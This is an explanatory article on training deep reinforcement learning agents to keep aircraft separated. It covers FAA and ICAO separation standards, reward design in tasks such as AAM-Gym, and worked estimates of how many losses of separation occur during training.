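# Safety during the training of deep reinforcement learning agents for aircraft separation

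## Aircraft separation as a reinforcement learning problem

Aircraft separation means keeping aircraft at least a required minimum distance apart in flight. Human air traffic controllers do most of this today, with automatic collision avoidance equipment on board as a backup. Researchers also train computer agents to do it, partly because they expect drones and air taxis to fill low-altitude airspace with more traffic than controllers could handle. The usual method is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical score for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

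An agent learning by trial and error repeatedly lets aircraft come too close before it learns to keep them apart, and it learns partly from those failures. The failures hurt nobody in a simulator, but they become a hazard when an agent starts or continues its training with real aircraft.

### Separation minima and what counts as too close

The required distance depends on the airspace and the surveillance equipment. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, sets the usual minimum at 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) en route, between airports, and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in terminal airspace, the busy region around an airport. The terminal minimum rises to 5 miles when controllers rely on a single ordinary radar and the aircraft are 40 miles or more from it, and the en route minimum can drop to 3 miles at lower altitudes where coverage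 is good enough. Two aircraft lined up for the same runway may fly 2.5 miles apart over the last 10 miles. Aircraft following a heavy aircraft need more distance because of wake turbulence.

Aircraft can be separated by height instead of horizontal distance. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet between aircraft flying on instruments up to flight level 410 (about 41,000 feet) and generally 2,000 feet above that level, so one airliner can legally cross directly over another. According to *Loss of Separation*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, a loss of separation normally requires a breach of both the horizontal and the vertical minimum at once. *Separation minima infringements* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office FOCA, gives an everyday example in which a private jet takes off behind a slower commercial aircraft on the same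 route and catches up with it.

A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. *Conflict Solving* defines two aircraft as being in conflict when their separation at the closest point of approach will be less than the minimum. They may still be 20 miles apart, and if a controller slows one of them in time, the conflict ends without a loss of separation. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) used "conflict" for two aircraft less than 3 nautical miles apart, which is an actual loss of separation.

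Pilots who keep clear of other traffic by looking out of the window follow another standard. US rules forbid them to pass over, under or ahead of an aircraft that has the right of way unless they are "well clear" of it, and leave the meaning of that phrase to the pilot's judgement. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to judge, so a US standards committee put numbers on it. Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, give the definition. A loss of well clear occurs when the aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically, their current courses would bring them within 4,000 feet horizontally, and a quantity called modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds. For two aircraft that are closing on each other,

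modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

where r is the horizontal range, c the closing speed and D the same 4,000 feet. It is a kind of time to collision, shortened so that a slow approach at close range still counts. Two aircraft heading straight for each other at a combined 300 knots reach the 35-second limit about 3.1 nautical miles apart. As the closing speed falls towards zero, the boundary shrinks towards 4,000 feet.

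A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer encounter than any of these. The technical standard for onboard collision avoidance defines it as aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022). The horizontal limit is about a sixtieth of the en route minimum. For incident reports, the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* uses a broader definition that covers any proximity under 500 feet that made a collision possible and any crew report of a collision hazard. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) uses the 500-foot and 100-foot limits for its learning agents, while other studies use a single distance. NMAC counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

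### Who keeps aircraft apart today

*The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers. The first, strategic conflict management, includes planning routes, altitudes and times before departure. The second, separation provision, takes place during the flight. In controlled airspace, controllers are responsible for it and direct where, when and how fast aircraft fly. The third, collision avoidance, acts only after separation has failed.

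For airliners, the third layer is mainly TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and issues instructions to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. Suchy (2024), who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, counted about 30,000 equipped aircraft worldwide. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow these instructions even when they conflict with air traffic control's. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, several defences normally remain after a loss of separation, including automatic ground alerts, TCAS, the pilots' own lookout and the controller, who is arguably the most important.

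ICAO deliberately keeps the second and third layers separate. Separation provision must reach its required safety level without counting on collision avoidance equipment, and that equipment must not depend on the components that provide separation. Most learning agents in this field work in the second layer, so by ICAO's reasoning they would have to be safe enough without counting the protection that TCAS adds.

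Automation in the third layer is already changing. ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS II, would cut the probability of an NMAC by about 20 per cent in simulation, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Its designers used dynamic programming, which calculates good actions in advance from a mathematical model of how encounters unfold. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without such a model and has to learn from the encounters it flies.

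### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form. At each time step, the agent observes a state (in aircraft separation, roughly the position and speed of every aircraft) and chooses an action, such as slowing down. The simulator then advances the traffic to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be negative. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In practice, an agent often sees only part of the state, which is more exactly called an observation.

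One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With the common value of 0.99, a penalty 100 decisions ahead keeps 37 per cent of its weight. In their 2020 experiments, Brittain and colleagues let each aircraft act every 12 seconds, so 100 decisions covered 20 minutes of flight.

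A policy maps the agent's observations to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state, and Q(s, a) estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy and value function are both neural networks, or two outputs of the same one. Training alternates between collecting experience and updating the networks. The agent flies under its current policy and records each state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with better results more likely, or to make the value estimates fit the recorded rewards more closely.

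Much of this flying takes place in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) that runs much faster than real time. It models aircraft performance, so an Airbus cannot slow down as a helicopter can. Research groups had been building their own scenarios, and nobody could compare the results. *BlueSky-Gym*, by Groot, Leto and colleagues, therefore packaged the simulator into seven standard tasks with a common programming interface. Each task generates new random traffic for every episode, which stops an agent from memorising one sequence of moves.

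### On-policy and off-policy learning

The algorithms differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm updates the network only from flights under the current policy, or one very close to it, and then needs new ones. An off-policy algorithm can learn from experience that other policies produced, including its own much earlier versions, so it stores many old transitions and reuses them. Off-policy learning therefore gets more out of each simulated flight. Groot and colleagues found this difference in their benchmark, but also noted that on-policy updates take less computation, which makes them attractive when flights are quick to simulate. When many simulators run in parallel, on-policy workers have to synchronise so that they all fly the latest network, but off-policy workers do not. In 2023 Brittain and colleagues ran one algorithm of each kind for 10,000 iterations, and the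 off-policy one trained on 2.36 billion transitions while the on-policy one trained on 256 million. The distinction matters for safety because each new flight by a partly trained agent could lead to a violation.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the usual on-policy choice. For each action taken, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others, but a clipping rule removes the benefit of changing a probability by more than a set proportion in one update. For example, if the policy accelerated with probability 0.30 in some situation and acceleration proved better than average, the clipping limit of 0.2 that Brittain, Yang and Wei used would remove any benefit from raising that probability beyond 0.36. A small bonus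 for randomness keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an off-policy method, learn Q-values. After each transition, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. To explore, the agent takes a random action some fraction of the time, and that fraction shrinks during training. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is also off-policy, but it trains a separate policy alongside its Q-values and builds exploration into the objective. It maximises reward plus a weighted measure of how random the policy is, so the policy stays varied unless particular actions lead to higher rewards.

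### The AAM-Gym corridor task

*AAM-Gym* (Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), from the US research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a formulation in enough detail to work through by hand. AAM stands for advanced air mobility, the planned use of electric aircraft as taxis and couriers over cities. The simulated aircraft flew in BlueSky along copies of New York's helicopter routes, between 29 landing sites, at cruising speeds of 87 to 150 knots. Flight planning had already assigned each aircraft a route and an altitude, with some random error in the altitude. These assignments ruled out head-on meetings, but aircraft could still overtake one another or meet where routes crossed.

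Each aircraft is an agent, called the ownship, that treats all other aircraft as intruders. The ownship observes 9 numbers about itself, which give its heading, altitude, acceleration, speed, distance to its destination and the relative positions of its next two waypoints. It observes 11 numbers about each intruder, which give the intruder's relative position and altitude, acceleration, speed, distance to destination, straight-line distance from the ownship and next two waypoints. Some networks need an input of fixed size, so the task allows for 30 intruders and fills empty places with zeros, which gives 339 numbers in total.

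The agent has three actions: slow down, hold the current speed, or speed up. It cannot turn, climb or descend, so it can separate aircraft only through timing.

The reward at each step is the sum of a separation term and an action term, minus a fixed time penalty Ω of 0.001. The action term is 0 for holding speed and −ψ for changing it, with ψ also 0.001. The separation term depends on d, the distance in metres to the nearest intruder:

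- −1 if d is below 150 m, the NMAC threshold in this task;
- −α + δd if d is at least 150 m and below 3,000 m, with α = 1 and δ = 0.0003;
- 0 at 3,000 m or more.

At 151 m, for instance, the separation term is −1 + 0.0003 × 151 = −0.9547. The table lists values calculated the same way for other distances.

| Distance to nearest intruder | Separation term | Total reward, speed held | Total reward, speed changed |
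|---|---|---|---|
| 149 m | −1 | −1.001 | −1.002 |
| 151 m | −0.9547 | −0.9557 | −0.9567 |
| 450 m | −0.8650 | −0.8660 | −0.8670 |
| 2,999 m | −0.1003 | −0.1013 | −0.1023 |
| 3,000 m | 0 | −0.0010 | −0.0020 |

The reward is never positive, so an aircraft does best by keeping its penalties small. The time penalty discourages aircraft from loitering to avoid conflicts, and the penalty for speed changes discourages needless instructions. The task counts a loss of well clear at 450 m as a separate safety measure, but the reward does not jump at that distance. The reward also does not use the FAA minima. Even its 3,000 m cut-off is only a little over half the 3-mile terminal minimum. Crossing the NMAC threshold from 151 m to 149 m increases the penalty by 0.0453 per step, less than half the increase of about 0.1 when an aircraft comes just inside 3,000 m, and this affects what an agent has reason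 to avoid.

### One network for every aircraft

Brittain, Yang and Wei trained one network and put a copy of it on every aircraft. Training a separate learner for each aircraft tends to be unstable, because each learner faces traffic whose behaviour keeps changing as the others learn. Training is centralised, in that all the aircraft contribute experience to the same updates, but execution is decentralised, because each aircraft acts on its own observations without consulting a central computer. The reward is local, so when two aircraft lose separation, only those two receive the penalty. The state representation relies on every aircraft being able to observe the position and motion of the others, for example through ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their position.

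D2MAV-A is a form of PPO with an attention network in front. The attention network scores each intruder for its relevance to the ownship, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the intruders' data into one vector of fixed length. The same network can then handle three intruders or thirty. All aircraft share this network, so one update changes the behaviour of all the traffic at once. If the new network weights are worse, every aircraft in the sector performs worse, and no aircraft with the older, better weights is left to give way.

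Training requires a large amount of simulated flying. In 2020, each update used 30 BlueSky episodes run in parallel, and training took 100,000 episodes. For AAM-Gym, Brittain and colleagues trained D2MAV-A and a variant of DQN for 100 hours each. They ran 40 simulators in parallel, each with the same 25-minute scenario of 100 aircraft. The better of two versions of D2MAV-A collected about 342 million aircraft states in that time. The DQN agent initially chose 99.9 per cent of its actions at random, and this share fell to 0.01 per cent over 500,000 steps.

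After training, the researchers freeze the best set of weights and run it through test traffic. In AAM-Gym, the best set was the one with the highest average reward over 25 consecutive iterations. The tests were 100 runs of the training scenario and 100 runs of a new one with 678 aircraft over five hours. The main measure was the risk ratio, which is the number of NMACs with the agent in control divided by the number in the same traffic when every aircraft simply follows its flight plan. A ratio of 0.5 means the agent halved the number of NMACs, and a ratio above 1 means it increased the number. All the AAM-Gym agents scored below 1 on both scenarios. The ratio covers only the frozen weights and excludes NMACs from the 100 hours of training.

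## How many violations occur during training

Researchers rarely publish the total number of losses of separation an agent causes during training. For D2MAV-A, which Brittain and colleagues introduced in 2020, the published figures are detailed enough to estimate it. Depending on the assumptions, between about 6,500 and 24,000 aircraft lost separation in the sector where the agent learned fastest, and between 115,000 and 432,000 in the sector where it learned slowest.

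### Estimating the total for D2MAV-A

The researchers built three simulated en route sectors, A, B and C, with different layouts of crossing routes. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s entered the sector at random intervals, and each could change only its speed. The score was the number of aircraft that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft, so a perfect score was 30.

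For comparison, a policy that chose every action at random had mean scores of 17.77 in sector A, 10.36 in sector B and 17.45 in sector C. Under this policy, almost two thirds of the aircraft in sector B lost separation at least once.

D2MAV-A starts with random network weights, so its first actions are probably close to random. It must complete 30 episodes, or 900 flights, before its first update. If the untrained network does as badly as the random policy, about 589 of those 900 aircraft lose separation in sector B (30 × 19.64). Each loss involves two aircraft, so there are at least 295 separate losses. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because random weights can make a network choose one action, such as speeding up, more often than others, and the researchers did not publish the untrained network's score.

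Training counted as converged when the average score over 150 episodes first reached the optimum of 30. No episode can score above 30, so this takes 150 perfect episodes in a row, or 4,500 flights at 30 aircraft per episode. D2MAV-A converged after 3,994 episodes (about 120,000 flights) in sector A, 17,390 episodes (about 522,000 flights) in sector B and 68,912 episodes (about 2.07 million flights) in sector C.

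A total also depends on how quickly the violations fell. The simplest assumption is a straight line from the random policy's level to zero at convergence. If v is the number of aircraft that lose separation per episode at the start and N is the number of episodes to convergence, then

total = ½ × v × N

For sector B this gives ½ × 19.64 × 17,390, or about 170,800 aircraft.

The straight line probably gives too high a total. Agents often improve quickly at first and slowly later, and Brittain and colleagues describe D2MAV-A as quickly learning a good policy in all three sectors. A second assumption allows for this. Suppose the number of violations falls by the same percentage in every episode and reaches one aircraft per 150 episodes at convergence. Then

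total = (v − 1/150) × N / ln(150v)

and the estimate for sector B drops to about 42,700.

| | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy's score out of 30 | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |
| Aircraft losing separation per episode | 12.23 | 19.64 | 12.55 |
| Same, over the first 30 episodes | 367 | 589 | 377 |
| Episodes to convergence | 3,994 | 17,390 | 68,912 |
| Flights to convergence | 119,820 | 521,700 | 2,067,360 |
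| Total losing separation, straight-line fall | 24,400 | 170,800 | 432,400 |
| Total losing separation, constant percentage fall | 6,500 | 42,700 | 114,600 |

Both estimates assume that the agent improves steadily. If it got worse for a while, or kept performing poorly for thousands of episodes before improving, the real total would be higher. The estimates also apply only to an agent trained from scratch, since starting with weights trained in another sector can greatly shorten training.

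In a simulator, training for 100,000 episodes, or 3 million flights, took only three to five hours on a single workstation.

### What the final score adds

After training, Brittain and colleagues froze the weights and ran another 200 episodes in each sector. D2MAV-A scored a perfect 30 in every episode in sectors B and C. In sector A, its mean score was 29.99, with a standard deviation of 0.141.

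A single pair of aircraft losing separation would produce these figures. If 199 episodes score 30 and one scores 28, the mean is 29.99 and the standard deviation is 0.141. If two episodes scored 29 instead, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be only 0.10. The final policy therefore seems to have failed once in 6,000 flights. The researchers suggest that some arrangements of traffic may leave no way to keep aircraft 3 miles apart, in which case the system would alert a human controller.

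Training in sector A continued for 96,006 episodes after the agent converged. If one pair of aircraft lost separation every 200 episodes during that period, about 960 more aircraft lost separation in total. This rate is uncertain because it is based on a single failure, and the 200 episodes without a failure in the other sectors do not rule out a small failure rate there.

An agent's final score is a poor guide to how many violations occurred during training. D2MAV, an older version of the agent without the attention network, scored 29.95 in sector A, almost the same as D2MAV-A. But D2MAV needed 80,398 episodes to converge, 20 times as many as D2MAV-A. On the straight-line assumption, about 492,000 aircraft would have lost separation before it converged, compared with 24,400 for D2MAV-A.

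### The AAM-Gym training run

In AAM-Gym, Brittain and colleagues plotted NMACs and reward over the 100 hours of training. Each point is the average of 40 parallel simulations with 100 aircraft each, or 4,000 flights in total. The NMAC count fell as the reward rose. They did not add up the NMACs over the whole run.

The researchers compared the agents with unequipped aircraft, which follow their flight plans. This baseline is more practical than random actions because an operator could choose to fly without a separation agent but would never fly at random. All the agents soon outperformed the unequipped aircraft. However, the DQN variant, DDQN, at times earned a much lower reward than the unequipped aircraft, which the researchers attribute to how it explores. The reward also includes penalties for time and for speed changes, so these drops cannot be converted directly into a number of near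 mid-air collisions (NMACs).

The agents also completed different numbers of training iterations in the same 100 hours. An iteration ends only when every aircraft has reached its destination, so it takes longer when an agent slows aircraft down to keep them apart. Two curves with the same number of iterations can therefore cover different amounts of flying.

The table gives each agent's risk ratio after training, on the training scenario and on the unseen one, and the equivalent ratio for losses of well clear. The best agent was a version of D2MAV-A with separate networks for the policy and the value function.

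| Agent | Risk ratio, training scenario | Risk ratio, unseen scenario | Well-clear ratio, training scenario | Well-clear ratio, unseen scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A, separate networks | 0.0107 | 0.4875 | 0.5009 | 0.7159 |
| D2MAV-A, shared network | 0.2443 | 0.5926 | 0.6722 | 0.7808 |
| DDQN | 0.4706 | 0.5694 | 0.6667 | 0.8654 |

The best agent prevented about 99 per cent of NMACs in the traffic it had trained on and about 51 per cent in the new traffic. It may have learned the details of the one scenario it flew over and over. This seems a likelier explanation than heavier traffic, since the new scenario had only about 136 aircraft an hour and the training scenario had 240. Brittain and colleagues suggest that the agent may need more training or a more complex training scenario. An agent that continued learning in the new traffic would start with nearly half as many NMACs as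 unequipped aircraft, even though its learning curve on the old traffic looked almost finished.

DDQN's risk ratio had a standard deviation of 0 over 100 runs of each scenario. Every run of a scenario produced the same ratio, so the 100 runs gave no more evidence about DDQN's risk in that scenario than one run would have.

### What a learning curve leaves out

A learning curve shows an agent's performance at each stage of training. The total number of violations is the area under a curve of violations per episode, but several common ways of presenting results make that area hard to calculate.

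Smoothing can hide violations in learning curves. The 2020 curves for D2MAV-A use a 150-episode rolling average, so if 20 of the 30 aircraft lose separation in one episode and the other 149 episodes are perfect, the average score drops only from 30 to 29.87. Smoothing also blurs the start of training, when violations are most frequent. The first full average covers 4,500 flights, and in sector B about 2,900 of them would end in a loss of separation if the agent still did no better than random actions. Averaging over parallel simulators has a similar effect. In AAM-Gym, ten NMACs in one simulation and none in the other 39 would appear as 0.0025 NMACs per aircraft.

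Choosing the best weights removes bad periods from the results. The AAM-Gym researchers chose theirs using a 25-iteration window, which covers 100,000 flights. This is a sensible way to choose a policy to use, but the test results then describe the agent at its best, and would be the same even if its performance had collapsed an hour later. An operator training an agent on real aircraft could also go back to earlier weights, but the flights during the collapse would already have taken place.

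Many papers plot only the return, which combines safety with other goals. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single aircraft to reach a waypoint through crossing traffic. Its agent uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an action. The paper compares this agent with PPO and three other algorithms over 10,000 episodes, but its training curves show only the combined reward, which started at about −1,500 and improved quickly for most of the agents within the first 500 episodes.

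PPO settled at about −80, slightly better than the diffusion agent, but it was much less safe in later tests. With 48 intruders, PPO came within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same flight level, the study's definition of an NMAC, in 6.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.2 per cent for the diffusion agent. PPO came within 10 kilometres of another aircraft, the study's threshold for a loss of separation, in 10.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 2.8 per cent for the diffusion agent.

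The breakdown of the test rewards helps to explain this. PPO averaged about −98 for progress towards the waypoint and −2 for safety, so safety made up roughly 2 per cent of the total. If the proportions were similar late in training, the reward curve mostly measured navigation.

Li and colleagues deliberately let the agent break separation limits while it explored, and used penalties to teach it not to. Over 12 stages of training, they raised the threshold for a loss of separation from 4.5 to 10 kilometres and the number of intruders from 3 to 36. Two aircraft 6 kilometres apart were therefore acceptable in the first stage but in violation by the last. The researchers did not publish a count of violations for each episode, and early and late counts would not have been comparable because the threshold changed.

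*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) plots a success rate during training, but only for agents learning to navigate. An episode counted as a success if each aircraft left at the right point, stayed inside the sector and received fewer than 30 instructions, with no requirement to keep aircraft separated.

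One study reported separation results only for trained avoidance agents. Each agent controlled two aircraft that had to stay 5 nautical miles apart. One agent could choose only 10-degree turns, which the software combined into larger instructions. This agent lost separation in 1 of 100 test episodes. The other chose from 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, and lost separation in 9 of 100.

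Both avoidance agents trained for 2 million steps with no penalty for losing separation, then for another 30 million with the penalty. At 300 steps per episode, the second stage lasted about 100,000 episodes. If the better agent had lost separation in 1 per cent of these, as it did in the final test, it would have done so about 1,000 times. The real number was probably higher, because the agent would have performed worse early on. However, the 1 per cent rate is uncertain, since it comes from a single failure, and Carvell and colleagues do not report how many losses occurred during training.

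Brittain and colleagues also gave no NMAC figures for the 10,000 iterations used to train D2MAV-A's 2023 successor. They reported a risk ratio of 0.05 when at least 95 per cent of aircraft used the new agent, but this comes from tests after training.

### Studies that tracked violations during training

Two recent studies published safety measures from the training period. In the NASA report *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to steer one drone away from another. The agent practised on 150 encounters, repeated over 50 rounds called epochs, for a total of 7,500. After each epoch, the researchers also tested it on 100 other encounters.

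They plotted the percentage of the 150 encounters in each epoch that the agent resolved, so a reader can estimate the number of failures by multiplying the unresolved percentage by 150. They also plotted the closest distance between the two drones in any encounter of the epoch while the conflict was unresolved. This minimum is useful because one dangerous encounter is enough to change it, but would barely change an average over 150 encounters.

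The success rate became very high early in training, but Yarramreddy and colleagues concluded that the agent had not converged after 50 epochs. The share of random actions, which the agent took to explore, began at 100 per cent and never fell below 25 per cent, so some training failures may have come from random turns that the learned policy would not have chosen.

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, plotted the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in each training episode. They simulated two companies delivering packages near Dallas, each with ten drones and its own PPO-based policy. When two drones came within 100 metres of each other, the simulator counted an NMAC and removed both. When all the drones acted at random, NMACs averaged 7.99 per episode, and only 3.96 of the 20 drones completed their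 flights on average.

When both companies were learning, rewards levelled off after about 1,200 episodes, or 24,000 flights. NMACs had fallen towards zero by then, but some still occurred in the rest of the 2,500-episode run. In 300 test episodes after training, the two policies averaged 0.22 NMACs per episode, or about one for every 91 flights.

These figures allow an estimate like the one for D2MAV-A. If NMACs per episode fell in a straight line from 7.99 to 0.22 over the first 1,200 episodes and then stayed at that level, a full training run had about 5,200 NMACs. If they fell by a constant percentage each episode instead, the run had about 2,900. Sharifi and colleagues did five training runs, each with a different random seed, so the estimated total for all five is between 14,000 and 26,000.

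Removing drones after an NMAC lowers these numbers, since no drone can have more than one. With random actions, there were nearly 4 NMACs per episode at each of the two points where routes merged, but only 0.10 at the crossing further along, because few drones got that far. Real aircraft would usually continue after a near miss and could have another.

The researchers also tested a set of hand-written rules, which needed no training and averaged 0.77 NMACs per episode. Over the 1,200 episodes that the policies took to level off, the rules would have caused about 920 NMACs, while the policies caused between 2,600 and 4,900 on the two assumptions above. After that, the policies averaged 0.55 fewer NMACs per episode than the rules, so they would need another 3,000 to 7,300 episodes to make up for the extra NMACs from training.

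## Why an agent that has just begun to learn loses separation

An untrained agent probably keeps aircraft apart little better than one that acts at random, because its network has not yet learned anything about traffic. It also improves slowly, because it must take more random actions to learn and often receives the penalty for a mistake only when it is too late to correct it.

### Random initial weights

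Brittain and colleagues blamed D2MAV-A's random starting weights for its initial training cost. The network calculates a score z for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action a = exp(z_a) / sum of exp(z) over all actions

Suppose the untrained network happens to produce scores of 2 for slowing down, −1 for holding speed and 1 for speeding up. The probabilities are then 70.5, 3.5 and 25.9 per cent. The aircraft will usually slow down, even if another aircraft is catching up from behind.

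*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, found that the initial policy had a surprisingly large effect on learning. It recommends making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller. In the example above, the scores would shrink to 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01, and each action would have a probability of about a third. This change alone improved performance by 66 per cent on a task with a simulated humanoid robot. The gain for aircraft could be quite different.

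Some algorithms depend more on the initial weights than others. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) found that SAC starts with a nearly even spread over its possible actions. TD3, an off-policy algorithm that adds only a little noise to a deterministic action, depends heavily on its initial weights. If its first outputs spread too widely, many fall at the limits of the allowed range, which for an aircraft could mean full acceleration or full deceleration. One remedy is to collect 10,000 transitions with uniformly random actions before using the policy, which would take about 33 hours of flying at one decision every 12 seconds.

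*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) treats an untrained network with no added noise as a fixed function with random parameters, which determines the states the agent visits. An aircraft's observations change little from one moment to the next, so such a network will often repeat the same arbitrary action for some time instead of choosing a new one at random at each step.

Choosing each action with equal probability is dangerous too. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained simulated air taxis that could raise, lower or hold their speed once a second, in steps of 5 knots. If each action has a probability of one third, and we ignore speed limits and the time an aircraft takes to respond, the change in speed after n seconds has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2n/3) knots.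 After a minute this is about 32 knots, and the difference in speed between two such aircraft has a standard deviation of about 45 knots. An air taxi that began at a safe distance behind another, at the same speed, could now be closing on it quickly, even though the flight plan contained no conflict.

### Exploration adds more randomness

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value, or Q-value, could miss a better action that it had underestimated. DQN therefore uses the epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest Q-value. In AAM-Gym, ε fell from 0.999 to 0.0001 over 500,000 steps, but Brittain and colleagues did not report how it declined between those values. Assuming one decision per step, the agent made about 250,000 random choices if ε fell in a straight line, or about 54,000 if it fell by the same percentage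 at every step.

With three actions, a random choice still picks the highest-valued one a third of the time. The agent therefore takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and does so at k decisions in a row with probability (1 − 2ε/3)^k.

| ε | One decision | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 33.4% | 0.42% | 0.0017% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 13.2% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
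| 0.1 | 93.3% | 70.8% | 50.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.93% | 99.87% |

An agent that acts every 12 seconds makes ten decisions in two minutes. Even when only one action in ten is random, it has just a 50 per cent chance of carrying out a two-minute plan without deviating from it. Not every deviation causes a loss of separation, since an aircraft that speeds up by mistake can often slow down again. Avoiding deviations may not help, however, because the action the agent values most is often wrong early in training.

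Random interruptions can also teach an agent to avoid a useful action. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses Pommerman, a video game in which players lay bombs that explode after a delay. In the worst case, only one of about 2 million (5⁹) sequences of moves keeps the player clear of its own bomb. An agent that moves at random will then almost certainly die, which may delay or prevent its learning to use bombs. Something similar could happen with aircraft. Speeding up to pass ahead of crossing traffic works only if the aircraft stays fast, so if random actions keep slowing it down, the agent may learn not to speed up.

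PPO needs no separate rule for random actions, because it draws every action from the policy's probabilities. Its bonus for randomness is a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

policy loss = −(clipped advantage term) − β × H, with H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

H is the entropy of the policy. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and about 1.10 if three actions are equally likely. Brittain and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for D2MAV-A, so the entropy term is at most 0.00011, about a ninth of the penalty for one speed change. Most of the early randomness in D2MAV-A therefore probably came from its untrained weights.

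Aziz and Wei used a β of 0.01, and their policies still had an entropy of about 0.35 to 0.5 at the end of training. A policy with one likely action and two equally unlikely ones has this entropy if it takes the likely action 86 to 92 per cent of the time. At one decision a second, it would take one of the unlikely actions about five to eight times a minute. But entropy is averaged over many states, so the policies' choices may have been almost deterministic near other traffic and almost random elsewhere.

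### How a penalty reaches the decision that caused it

A trained agent can react long before aircraft get close. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses a drone policy that adjusts speed early and smoothly. The policy learned to do this from penalties and rewards over millions of simulated interactions, without an explicit rule requiring it.

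A small example shows why this takes so many. An aircraft approaches a crossing and could avoid a loss of separation by slowing down at decision 1. It holds its speed instead, and from then on nothing it does can help. Decisions 2 and 3 bring no penalty, and decision 4 ends in a loss of separation and a penalty of −1. DQN updates each estimate as follows:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − old Q)

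In this example, all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.99 and the learning rate α is 0.5. For simplicity, only one action is available at decisions 2 to 4. The table gives the estimates after repeated flights through the same encounter, with one update per decision in the order flown.

| Losses of separation so far | Decision 1 (hold speed) | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
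| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.68 | −0.94 |
| 8 | −0.62 | −0.84 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Final value | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

The penalty moves back one decision per flight, so the estimate for the actual mistake does not change until the fourth loss of separation. With a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate takes 38 losses of separation to reach −0.5.

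Having three actions at every decision slows this down further. The target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and an untried action still has a value of 0. The penalty therefore cannot move back past a decision until the agent has tried all three actions there and found that each ends badly. In this example, an agent that always tries the untested actions first would need ten losses of separation before its estimate for holding speed at decision 1 fell below zero.

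DQN can reduce this number through replay, which stores transitions and repeats the updates on them. In principle, the agent could try all three actions at each of the later decisions in three flights, and replay could provide the remaining updates. But the agent has to take an action at least once before replay can use its result.

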